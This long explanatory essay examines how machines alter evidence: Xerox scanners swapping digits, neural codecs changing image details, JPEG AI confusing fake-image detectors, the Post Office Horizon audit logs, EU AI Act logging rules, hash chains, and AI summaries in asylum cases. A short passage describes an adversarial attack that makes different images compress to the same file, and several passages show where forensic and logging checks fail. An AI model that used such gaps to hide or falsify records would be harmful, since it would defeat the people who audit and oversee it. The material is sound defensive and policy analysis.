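Kriesel reported the fault to Xerox on 25 July 2013. Support staff had never heard of it, though some reproduced it on their own machines. He published his findings a week later, and on 6 August he spoke with Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice-president, and Francis Tse, an imaging engineer.

Xerox told David Kriesel that only the lowest of three quality settings used JBIG2, according to his *Conference call with Xerox*. Xerox called this setting "normal", although it was not the factory default. The machine's settings page and its 300-page manual both carried a small warning about character substitution. On this account, the machines were working as designed, and someone at the company using them had chosen a setting that saved space but reduced accuracy. Xerox also said that the problem affected only scanning, not photocopying, and that users had to change two settings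 to reproduce it, according to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*.

Xerox advised customers to use the factory defaults, including the "higher" quality setting, and assured them that these were safe. Three days after the call, Kriesel found wrong numbers in scans made with "higher" quality at 300 dots per inch, a finer resolution than the defaults required. Kriesel's *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* describes a further test in which the "highest" setting also changed numbers. The three settings produced files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, so the machine was evidently applying different levels of compression, but all three files contained errors.

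On 12 August, Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug could change numbers at every setting. Xerox released the first patches ten days later, and the version that Kriesel tested removed pattern matching. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch, but nobody knew how many received one, because Xerox sold through a decentralised network and had no complete list of customers.

No one knows how many documents the bug altered either. In Kriesel's tests, a single page was enough to produce errors every time, but he deliberately used small digits, so the results don't show how often the bug affected ordinary office documents.

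According to Kriesel, Tse agreed with him during the call that if someone disputed a document stored in JBIG2, the file could not prove them wrong. If the software replaces a 6 with a stored 8, the file contains the same reference as it would if the page had shown an 8. An examiner may be able to identify which characters the software reused, and therefore which are in doubt, but cannot recover the pixels it discarded.

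Kriesel, who called his own legal analysis amateurish, concluded that such scans have no legal value, whether or not they contain errors. That goes too far as a general rule, because a court could compare the scan with another copy or check whether a column of figures adds up to its stated total. But both checks rely on evidence from outside the disputed character.

### Miscompressions

Newer codecs can make similar errors in photographs. In *neural compression*, one neural network turns an image into a compact set of numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. Developers train the networks to keep files small and the rebuilt image close to the original. Some developers also reward realistic-looking results, which lets the second network add plausible detail that the file does not contain.

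*A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) describes a photograph in which HiFiC, a neural codec, changed a digit. The codec compressed the file from 4.1 megabytes to about 159 kilobytes. A small detail in the original showed the digits 2264-7668, but the rebuilt image clearly showed 2264-7664. Google's text-recognition software read the same wrong digits, so a second check of that image would have confirmed the error. In an ordinary JPEG compressed to almost the same size, the digits were hard to read. The JPEG looked worse, but its visible damage would have discouraged people from relying on the number.

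Hofer and Böhme define a *miscompression* as a difference in meaning between an image, or a detail of it, and the version rebuilt after neural compression. The meaning differs if a person asked to describe the relevant part in words would describe the two versions differently. This makes the definition partly subjective, since people notice different things and an object may carry meaning in only some cultures. They call the phenomenon new, though the Xerox scans had the same kind of error without a neural network.

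Their taxonomy sorts miscompressions by what happens to the image:

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights no longer appear lit; the cross on a church tower disappears; people vanish from a park |
| Geometry | Position, direction or outline | A French flag could pass for graffiti on the wall behind it; the nose and chin of a face in profile point a different way |
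| Shape | The form of an object | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights become round |

The same codec can produce both omissions, like the missing people, and substitutions, like the changed 8. Cases that involve a *symbol*, such as a digit, a road sign or a wedding ring, get a separate label because a small change to a symbol can reverse its meaning. For instance, when a green arrow becomes a round green light, it appears to let drivers go in any direction.

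Hofer and Böhme tested five neural codecs on three standard collections of photographs and inspected 552 rebuilt images by eye. They found miscompressions with every codec, mostly in small details. They did not measure how often the errors occur, but note that many images had none. Pictures of one large object against a plain background were less vulnerable.

Small details matter most in pictures that nobody expected to become evidence. Hofer and Böhme cite a bystander's photograph that helped police identify one of the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013. The relevant part took up 0.2% of the image. A codec could preserve the other 99.8% perfectly and score very well on average quality while changing the part investigators needed.

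*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) showed that an attacker can make small, calculated changes to images with different content so that a neural codec compresses them to exactly the same file. No viewer could then tell which image the sender had started with. The attack required full knowledge of the codec, and the paper also proposes a defence, but the result extends Kriesel's point about disputed documents from single characters to whole pictures.

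### JPEG AI and the tools that detect fakes

JPEG AI, the first international image-coding standard based on neural networks trained end to end, was published in February 2025. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) used its official reference software to study the related problem of whether forensic programs can still distinguish genuine photographs from fakes after compression.

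Researchers ran nine programs that detect AI-generated images on real and generated pictures, before and after compression. Averaged across the nine, the share of real photographs wrongly flagged as generated rose from 11% to 72% at the strongest compression they tested. At a much milder level, with about eight times as much data per pixel, the share was still 28%. At that level, one program flagged 97% of real photographs and another flagged 1%.

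JPEG AI probably has this effect because it rebuilds images with some of the same operations that image generators use, and so leaves similar traces. The compressed images scored well on standard quality measures, so poor picture quality does not explain the result. Ordinary JPEG, at the lowest quality tested, instead reduced false alarms slightly, to 7%, but raised the share of generated images that the programs missed from 28% to 55%.

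Cannas and colleagues also tested three programs that mark which parts of a photograph someone has altered. The accuracy score for one of them, TruFor, counts both missed and falsely marked areas as errors. It fell from 0.66 to 0.37 under the strongest JPEG AI compression, but only to 0.58 under ordinary JPEG at the lowest quality tested.

Retraining can reduce false alarms. After one detector of generated images was retrained on a set that included images compressed with JPEG AI, its false alarm rate fell from 96% to 65% at the strongest compression and from 32% to 16% at the milder level. The 16% rate matched its original rate on uncompressed images. An investigator would therefore need to know how a photograph was compressed and whether the detector's training covered that method.

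Cannas and colleagues measured JPEG AI's effect on forensic programs, and Hofer and Böhme studied other codecs, so these results do not show that JPEG AI changes digits or removes people. Someone who suspects that a picture has changed might check it with a forensic program, but JPEG AI compression alone may trigger an alarm, which makes this safeguard less useful.

### Learned reconstruction of MRI scans

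A similar problem arises in medicine before anyone compresses a file. An MRI scanner measures the strength of patterns in the image, from broad shading to fine edges, and a computer combines the measurements into a picture. Taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster, and a neural network can fill in what is missing using what it learned from earlier, complete scans. But the network may add a structure the patient doesn't have or smooth away a small real one.

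In 2020, Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six networks for reconstructing medical images. Barely visible changes to the input could severely distort the resulting image. The researchers also added small details, such as lettering, that were absent from the networks' training data. The damage ranged from blurring to complete removal. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, their results show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in patients' scans.

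Software can catch some errors by checking whether a picture agrees with the scanner's measurements. It cannot catch all of them, because two different pictures may agree with every measurement taken and differ only in what the scanner did not measure. To tell which is right, a doctor would need more measurements or another kind of test.

### Official limits on pattern matching

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline for *replacement scanning*, in which an office scans a paper document so that it can destroy the original. *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* (Johnson, 2015) reports that the guideline prohibited pattern matching and substitution from 16 March 2015. The rule was mandatory for federal agencies. Johnson adds that the Swiss body responsible for the long-term preservation of electronic records had recently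 adopted a similar rule.

The German ban goes further than the Xerox fault seems to require, because it also covers *soft pattern matching*, which reuses stored shapes but saves the differences between each shape and the original. Kriesel describes this method as lossless, since a viewer can use the differences to restore the page exactly. The guideline's 2017 wording forbids both methods under the name "symbol coding". The BSI explains that even a correct implementation cannot give the necessary legal certainty, because no one can reliably establish that the scan matches the original. This is a reasonable precaution if the paper no longer exists, since a court could not easily tell whether the software had saved every difference.

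The 2017 guideline bans symbol coding but allows other lossy compression if the office chooses a suitable method, so an ordinary JPEG could qualify. The ban would not cover a neural codec, though an office might struggle to show that a method that can change digits is suitable.

Following such a rule takes some technical knowledge. Manufacturers seldom advertise how their copiers match patterns, and a familiar file type does not guarantee that symbol coding was avoided. Slides from a German district archive (Metzger, 2021) list JBIG2 among the methods allowed in PDF/A, the version of PDF designed for long-term storage. BSI's *Ersetzendes Scannen (RESISCAN) Anlage P* (2020), the test specification for certifying a scanning process, requires a suitable compression method but does not mention symbol coding in that requirement.

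The guideline also requires offices to check scan quality, but they may inspect only samples when documents have normal protection needs and volumes are high. The defects it lists include missing pages and poor legibility. A clerk looking for these would probably pass a page with a sharp 85 in place of a 65, since finding that error means comparing the digits with the paper original one by one. Offices usually keep the paper for only days or weeks after replacement scanning, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Verfahren des Scannens in der elektronischen Aktenführung* (2024), a guide from Germany's federal archives. That leaves little time to catch errors like those caused by the Xerox bug, which went undiagnosed for eight years.

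### Whether substitution is inherent in compression

Manufacturers can reply that particular settings and faulty software cause these failures, not compression itself. Much of the evidence supports them. Kriesel, the bug's best-known critic, says JBIG2 was not the cause. He obtained correct scans of the same pages in another format, and the patch he tested fixed the fault by removing pattern matching. The neural codecs also differ in how they fail. Hofer and Böhme found that CDC, another codec with a generative network, was more likely than HiFiC to destroy text visibly, which makes misreading less likely.

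Developers of lossy compression methods can choose how the loss appears. They can let a doubtful digit blur, or replace it with a clear digit that may be wrong. The clear digit usually looks better, so developers who judge a codec by how its images look will tend to favour the second option. Hofer and Böhme similarly argue that putting more weight on realistic appearance during training leaves the network more freedom to invent detail. They are unsure whether any codec could avoid miscompressions entirely and still produce competitively small files.

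The reply also depends on somebody knowing which settings are safe. In August 2013, Xerox told its customers to rely on a setting that turned out to have the same fault, so a customer who had read the manual and followed the company's advice could still have made scans with wrong numbers.

The best time to catch a substitution is during compression, while the software still has the original. Hofer and Böhme suggest that a program could look for changes in meaning then and give the affected areas more data. For example, it could run text recognition on both versions and flag any digit that differed. More general checks are harder. When Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe the church tower before and after compression, only the first description mentioned the cross, but ChatGPT described the altered watch in another picture the same way both times.

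Users can also test a machine themselves by printing and scanning a page of numbers that Kriesel published, then comparing the two. On an affected copier, this would probably reveal the fault at once. Testing works less well for neural codecs because their errors seem to occur unpredictably, so a correct result on one photograph is weak evidence about the next. Until developers can prevent such errors, Hofer and Böhme recommend keeping neural compression out of public surveillance and self-driving cars, and labelling the compressed images in other uses. Kriesel had proposed similar warnings for scanners that kept the faulty mode, including a message that users must dismiss for every scan and a watermark to alert anyone who later receives the file.

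## Audit logs as evidence: the Post Office Horizon prosecutions and logging duties for AI

The faulty Xerox copiers misrepresented paper documents, so anyone who had kept the original could check the copy against it. An *audit log*, a record of events that a system writes for later inspection, usually has no such original, because the events are over by the time anyone reads it. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the British Post Office used data from Horizon, its computerised accounting system, to prosecute people who worked in its branches. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*, prosecutors relied on this data to prove that money was missing. But faults in Horizon could make money seem to be missing when it was not, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of branch managers, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts.

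These managers, called subpostmasters, ran their branches under contract. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. If the count was lower, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference. Nearly 600 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling in their case, found that bugs had caused false discrepancies in branch accounts many times. One bug had probably been in the system for five years before anyone discovered it.

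### From the counter to the management report

The counter grouped the transactions from each customer's visit into a *basket* and sent the finished basket to a data centre. Readers received the information from there in several versions.

The fullest version, which included the clerk's keystrokes, was in the audit store run by Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu. Software could write each item to the store only once, so that nobody could alter it afterwards. To get data from the store, the Post Office sent Fujitsu an "ARQ" request and normally received spreadsheets listing a branch's transactions and events.

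For everyday work, Post Office staff used management reports, which they could open without asking Fujitsu. Many of these came from Credence, a separate system that received copies of branch transactions. Credence did not reliably include keystrokes. A senior Post Office witness told the court that it did, until a colleague contradicted her. Credence's times also differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011, the auditors Ernst & Young warned that some users could change Credence reports, including ones that might serve as audit evidence, without a documented request or approval.

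Both sides' experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before issuing *transaction corrections*, its changes to a branch's accounts. Even at trial, the Post Office's lawyers used management reports to question subpostmasters, and Fraser called those reports confusing and contradictory.

### A disputed payment at Lepton

On 4 October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch withdrew £80 from a bank account, used it to pay a £76.09 phone bill and received £3.91 in change. The branch had a poor mobile connection at the time. The Post Office's *Horizon Spot Review* (2025) was a reply to outside investigators that the public inquiry later released. It uses the system logs to reconstruct what happened next.

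The payment began at 10:32. The counter tried four times to save the basket at the data centre. One attempt succeeded, but the confirmation never arrived, so the counter recorded all four as failures and logged the postmaster out. When he logged back on at 10:37, an automatic recovery process reversed the bill payment and the change. It kept the £80 withdrawal because the bank had already approved it.

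According to Horizon's figures, the bill was now unpaid and the customer had left with £80 in cash. The postmaster said he had stamped the bill as paid and handed over only £3.91. The customer later found that the phone company had cut off his line.

The Post Office fraud analyst Helen Rose investigated after the postmaster denied making the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. *Horizon data* (Rose, 2013) says that Credence "clearly" indicated that the postmaster had made the reversal. The entry carried his user name and the label "existing reversal", which normally meant that a clerk had typed in the number of an earlier session to cancel it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, looked at the underlying data and found a code showing that the recovery process had made the reversal.

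| Version | Who could read it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Branch transaction log | The subpostmaster, for 60 days | The reversal |
| Credence report | Post Office staff | An "existing reversal" under the postmaster's user name |
| ARQ spreadsheets | Post Office staff, after a request to Fujitsu | The reversal on one sheet, and a recovery event with the same time on another |
| Raw logs | Fujitsu engineers | A code for automatic recovery |

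The branch's own log was probably no clearer than Credence. A guide for branches, released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), explains the code "ER" only as "Existing Reversal".

The ARQ spreadsheets contained enough information to show the recovery, but a reader had to know to match a row on one sheet with a row on the other. Rose could do this because Jenkins had already explained the incident to her. She asked him whether it would have been clear without that explanation, and he replied that the standard spreadsheet might not make it easy. Rose pointed out that the Post Office used these basic extracts in court, and that without knowing what else to request, "we would not be giving a true picture".

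Rose's summary puts the payment at 10:42, five minutes after its reversal, and Fraser's judgment quotes the summary with the same time. The logs show the payment at 10:32, so 10:42 is probably a typing error.

Fraser wrote that if the postmaster had paid the £76.09 correction, the Post Office would have received money it was not entitled to. But Horizon expected £80 to leave the till and only £3.91 did, so the branch should have had £76.09 too much cash. The Post Office's reply lists surpluses of between £62.84 and £76.98 at the cash checks from 4 to 9 October. If that money came from the phone bill, the correction passed the customer's payment on to the phone company and cost the postmaster little or nothing. The more serious error was about who had made the reversal, because the postmaster reported that staff had implied he was a thief.

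The Post Office maintained that the subpostmaster must have known about the reversal, because Horizon would have printed a "disconnected session" receipt. Jenkins had found no sign of that receipt in the events data. He suspected the counter had crashed and restarted, in which case the clerk might not have known what to do. The example receipts attached to the Post Office's reply came from a test system, not from Lepton.

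The reply also argues that the ordinary transaction logs would not have helped the postmaster, because they would show that a reversal had happened but not that it was automatic. The reply thereby concedes that these logs could not have cleared him, which is a good reason to fetch the raw logs.

Rose and Jenkins both thought that Horizon had worked as it should. The fault was in the labelling, and Jenkins said it would be relatively simple to add a column to the ARQ spreadsheet. In the email chain *Lepton logs*, Rose (2013) held off from requesting the change because there might be "deeper issues" with how the Post Office saw its data. By June 2013, her report recommended marking every system-created reversal clearly, in both Fujitsu's data and Credence. In *Lepton*, Posnett (2013) forwarded the report to a colleague and saw only "a remote possibility" of a problem for prosecutions. Six weeks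 later, the Post Office's lawyers told a defendant's solicitors that they had reviewed a Crown Court case in light of Rose's report and a second report, according to a letter released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

### Who could obtain the fuller records

Subpostmasters could look up their own transactions for 42 days, later 60, and print them on a till roll. In a busy branch, one day's roll could stretch across a courtroom. Subpostmasters could not open the audit store, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. Fraser concluded that they could not properly investigate a shortfall without the Post Office's help.

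The Post Office, in turn, depended on Fujitsu. Their contract covered a certain number of ARQ requests each year, and further requests cost extra. The parties never agreed on the price, but they discussed figures in the hundreds of pounds per request. Fraser found signs in the Post Office's documents that the charge had discouraged some requests. The Lepton postmaster reported being told that staff could not request the data because of its cost.

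Cost is a reasonable objection to checking everything. In many years, the Post Office issued more than 100,000 transaction corrections. At an assumed £200 each, checking them all against the audit store would have cost over £20 million a year, and the subpostmasters' own expert accepted that this would be disproportionate. A dozen requests for one criminal case would have cost £2,400 at that rate. Fraser accepted the use of management reports for routine corrections but held that the Post Office should consult the audit data whenever it was in dispute with a subpostmaster, above all in a prosecution.

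The Post Office's policy was to request the logs when it could not resolve an issue from other information. This works badly when the processed evidence is clear but wrong, as it does for pathologists who ask for the glass slide only when a scan looks defective. Nothing in the Credence report from Lepton, for example, suggested that anyone needed to look further.

### Entries that Fujitsu staff could make

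Fuller data would not have settled every dispute either, because some Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This claim was very controversial before the trial, but Fujitsu's witnesses then accepted it. The Post Office's witness Torstein Godeseth confirmed that such an entry would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

Before 2009, Fujitsu kept no logs of what these privileged users did. From then until July 2015, it recorded only when they logged on and off. The subpostmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of one powerful role between 2009 and 2019, or about one per working day. Fujitsu's witnesses described this as support work but could give very little detail, so nobody could say how many of these uses had changed a branch's accounts.

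Fraser nevertheless endorsed the Post Office expert's description of the audit store as a "gold standard" that could contain only events from the counter. That description is hard to reconcile with entries that only appeared to come from the counter. Fraser also counted gaps and duplicates in the audit store among the failures of Horizon's controls. The store was much better evidence than Credence, but it was still a rendering, and its accuracy depended on who could write to the system that fed it.

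The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Five more volumes will trace the system's history. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote in July 2026 that they were still some months from being ready (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He has already cast doubt on one of his early working assumptions that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 is far more robust than its predecessors.

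### The presumption that computers work correctly

English law once required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in 1999. Since then, courts have presumed under the common law that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice still described the law this way in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change it.

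A defendant can rebut the presumption, but subpostmasters had little evidence to do so. Horizon did not alert its users to bugs. Fujitsu held the records that might have exposed one, and a request for them was easier to justify with some evidence of a fault, which subpostmasters lacked. A shortfall on the screen could therefore stand as proof of missing money when the only evidence against it was the subpostmaster's word.

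The presumption was probably not the main cause of the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon's problems and to disclose what it knew about them. A prosecutor who withholds known faults can mislead a court with or without the presumption.

The presumption was still in force in February 2026, when members of the House of Lords debated an amendment to remove it. Under the amendment, prosecutors would have to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software behind their evidence were reliable, and the defence could then challenge that demonstration (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). The minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on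 computer evidence*.

Such a change would help defendants whose shortfalls came from bugs. It might have done little for the Lepton postmaster, because the system had worked as designed and could have passed a reliability test. He needed a way to challenge what the word "reversal" meant in the report.

Whether a computer was working properly is a harder question when the evidence comes from AI. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, by academics studying AI in criminal justice, calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated because many systems now produce probabilities. A face-recognition program that is right 95% of the time may be working as designed when it identifies the wrong person.

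### Event logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The requirements cover an AI agent only if its intended use falls into a high-risk category.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, and to monitoring how it performs once it is on the market and in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to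 a match and the identity of the people who verified the match.

Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. In remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards better against carelessness than against a poor image, because both people may be looking at the same image.

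Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the organisation using the system to each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Six months is longer than the 60 days that subpostmasters had, and it would have covered the Lepton inquiry, which reached Fujitsu's engineer within four months. Many of the Horizon appeals came years after the events, outside that period. The duty also covers only logs "under their control", and a company that uses a recruitment system on the developer's servers may hold no detailed logs itself. It would then be in much the same position as the Post Office with Fujitsu. Article 21 lets authorities demand logs from the developer, but none of these articles gives a rejected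 applicant the right to read them.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What logging standards leave open

The Act specifies little about what a log must contain and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. These are voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

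One candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC, 2025). By June 2026 it had reached the final-draft stage, while its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

The ISO/IEC draft groups the triggers for a log entry by source. Normal operation can trigger an entry through a software error, an unusual input, a user's request or the outcome of that request. Automated monitoring can trigger one by detecting an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. Human oversight is a separate category. If a company recorded the category in each entry, a reader could tell a person's intervention from an automatic one, which was impossible in the Credence report.

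The draft requires some information and only recommends the rest, and its data structure is only an example, so two companies could follow the standard and produce logs that are hard to compare. It has no separate heading for an agent's use of tools, though an entry about a user's request could include it. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft requires risk management to identify the appropriate events to log. This gives developers a large say in what is logged, and a risk they failed to foresee may leave no entries.

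The introduction to the international standard acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It also warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

Many developers log what agents do with OpenTelemetry, an open-source set of formats for monitoring software. As of late 2025, its conventions for generative AI included details such as the type of operation and the name of the model by default. The text of prompts and answers was opt-in, as were the inputs and results of tool calls. This is reasonable because such text may contain private data and takes up a lot of space. But a reviewer with a default log might see that an agent ran a command-line tool at 10:37 without being able to see which command it ran. To find out, the reviewer would need the agent's full transcript, which may not have been kept.

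### Hash-chained logs

A log is also poor evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. One defence is a *hash chain*. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and in a chained log each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the previous fingerprint.

Here is a toy version with three entries based on the Lepton payment, in whole pounds. The rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new entry's amount and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

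| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bill payment | 76 | 7 × 0 + 76 = 76 | 76 |
| 2. Reversal | 76 | 7 × 76 + 76 = 608 | 08 |
| 3. Cash withdrawal | 80 | 7 × 8 + 80 = 136 | 36 |

Suppose someone later changes the reversal from 76 to 67. The second fingerprint becomes 99 instead of 08, and the third becomes 73 instead of 36. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the stored fingerprints no longer match.

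The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing the reversal to 176 also gives 08, so the alteration would go unnoticed. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many possible fingerprints that nobody can feasibly find a second entry with the same one. The fingerprint also covers the whole entry, including the time and the user name.

A person who controls the entire log can still change an entry and recalculate everything after it. The operator can guard against this by promptly giving the latest fingerprint, in this case 36, to somebody outside the organisation, who does not need to see the log. If the recalculated chain later ends in 73, the mismatch with the outsider's copy will reveal the change.

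The chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. If Horizon had used one, the chain would have preserved the label "existing reversal" beside the postmaster's name. It would also have given a valid fingerprint to any transaction that a Fujitsu engineer added at the end of the log under a subpostmaster's name.

Missing events are no easier to detect. If the software had never recorded the reversal, the chain would have gone straight from 76 to 7 × 76 + 80 = 612, giving a final fingerprint of 12. An outsider who held that fingerprint would find that the log matched it. Numbering the entries would not help, because the software would number only those it wrote.

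To find false or missing entries, a reviewer needs a record that somebody else made. At Lepton, the problem was discovered because the phone company's accounts showed an unpaid bill while the customer held a stamped one. A reviewer could similarly compare the log of an AI agent that shops online with the shop's own record of the order.

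## Officials deciding from AI summaries of interviews and recordings

Public bodies now use language models to write summaries and reports for officials who are accountable for what they decide or sign. In Britain, a caseworker deciding an asylum claim can read an AI summary of the claimant's interview. In parts of the United States, police officers sign reports that AI has drafted from their body-camera audio. A fuller record usually exists, but officials may have little time or reason to check the AI's text against it.

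### The asylum interview and its summary

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, normally interviews asylum claimants about the persecution they fear. A caseworker then reads the transcript and the other evidence, and grants or refuses the claim. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript, to help the caseworker get to know the case or return to it after a gap. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country.

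Caseworkers may not decide a claim from the summary alone and must first read all the evidence and case notes, as the minister Norris told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026).

An asylum interview transcript can be incomplete before AI summarises it, and the summary cannot restore answers that the claimant had no time to give. The chief inspector of borders, Tuckett (2026), reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that some caseworkers asked claimants to limit their answers and explored important facts inadequately.

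### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tested the summaries in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first period, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not; in the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The Home Office chose the units because they were available. It did not report assigning staff at random, so the groups may have differed in experience or in the difficulty of their cases.

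Caseworkers with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies a review time of about 49 minutes instead of 72. The newsletter writer Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. That is a little too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping any of it. The published figures do not show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped parts of the transcripts.

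User ratings came from 26 people who answered a survey after the first period. Most said the summary helped them understand the case quickly (77%) and that they would keep using it (65%), but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in its contents. Ministers and critics have both repeated the 23% figure, which probably represents six people. Only six people answered the survey after the second period, and the Home Office excluded their replies.

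Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants during the pilot, but it also meant the pilot could not test whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary.

The Home Office looked for an effect on decisions by having reviewers score a sample from each group in Calibre, its quality-assurance system. The reviewers found a similar share of sound decisions in both groups and attributed none of the faults to the tool. The evaluation does not give the sample size. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases and judged about half the decisions in each group sound, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 11 percentage points either way. The tool could therefore have made decisions noticeably better or worse without the comparison showing it.

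Calibre scores are uncertain. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

The pilot did not measure discordance, meaning how often the same caseworker would decide the same claim differently with and without the summary. Comparing totals for two groups of caseworkers would hide changes in opposite directions if they almost cancelled out, as they did in the large pathology trials. None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but a caseworker who relied on a summary without noticing that it left out a fact could not have reported the effect of that omission.

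### The summaries in use since April 2026

The tool came into general use on 27 April 2026, and specialists now check only a sample of its summaries. They had checked 203 by the end of July, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, according to freedom-of-information replies that Illingworth describes. The figures don't account for the other 19. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of these failed again.

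Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation that opposes the tools, calculates failure rates of 22% at the first review and 15% at the second, and calls both significantly higher than the pilot's 9% (Electronic Immigration Network, *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*). If the second review is final and the sample was random, 15% is the better estimate, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

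The comparison with the pilot is uncertain because the marking rules differed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. After the rollout, a summary failed if specialists thought it was no use for getting to know the case, or if it scored 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also scored relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail because of a low relevance score. The newer failure rate may therefore exclude some summaries with omissions that the pilot would have counted, and include some that were accurate but unhelpful.

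Critics also point out that the 203 checks covered only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate multiplies an average monthly caseload by four, although the tool had been running for only about three months, and the Home Office has not published how many summaries the tool produced. The main problem is that bad summaries outside the sample can still reach caseworkers, whereas the pilot checked every summary and kept the bad ones from them. At a failure rate of 15%, every 1,000 unchecked summaries would include about 150 bad ones. The low percentage matters less, because a random sample of 203 estimates an error rate about equally well for 50,000 summaries or 70,000.

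Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Unless the Home Office produced very few summaries, caseworkers either missed most of the faulty ones or did not report them. Failing to report a faulty summary would do little harm if the caseworker had read the transcript and disregarded the summary.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original. The government answers that caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway. But a caseworker who reads the summary first and then the transcript may still never compare them point by point, and may pay less attention to passages the summary left out. The monthly quality check covers whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but it does not cover the summary.

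Claimants would be well placed to spot a missing fact, but they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that AI was used. They can correct the record of their interview. A legal opinion commissioned by the campaigners concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's AI guidance. It also warned of possible data-protection breaches if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. No court has settled these questions.

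It is also unclear whether the tools speed up the system as a whole. Open Rights Group found that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had risen by 29%. But the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, so there were fewer cases to decide. Neither the drop in decisions nor the longer wait isolates the effect of the summaries.

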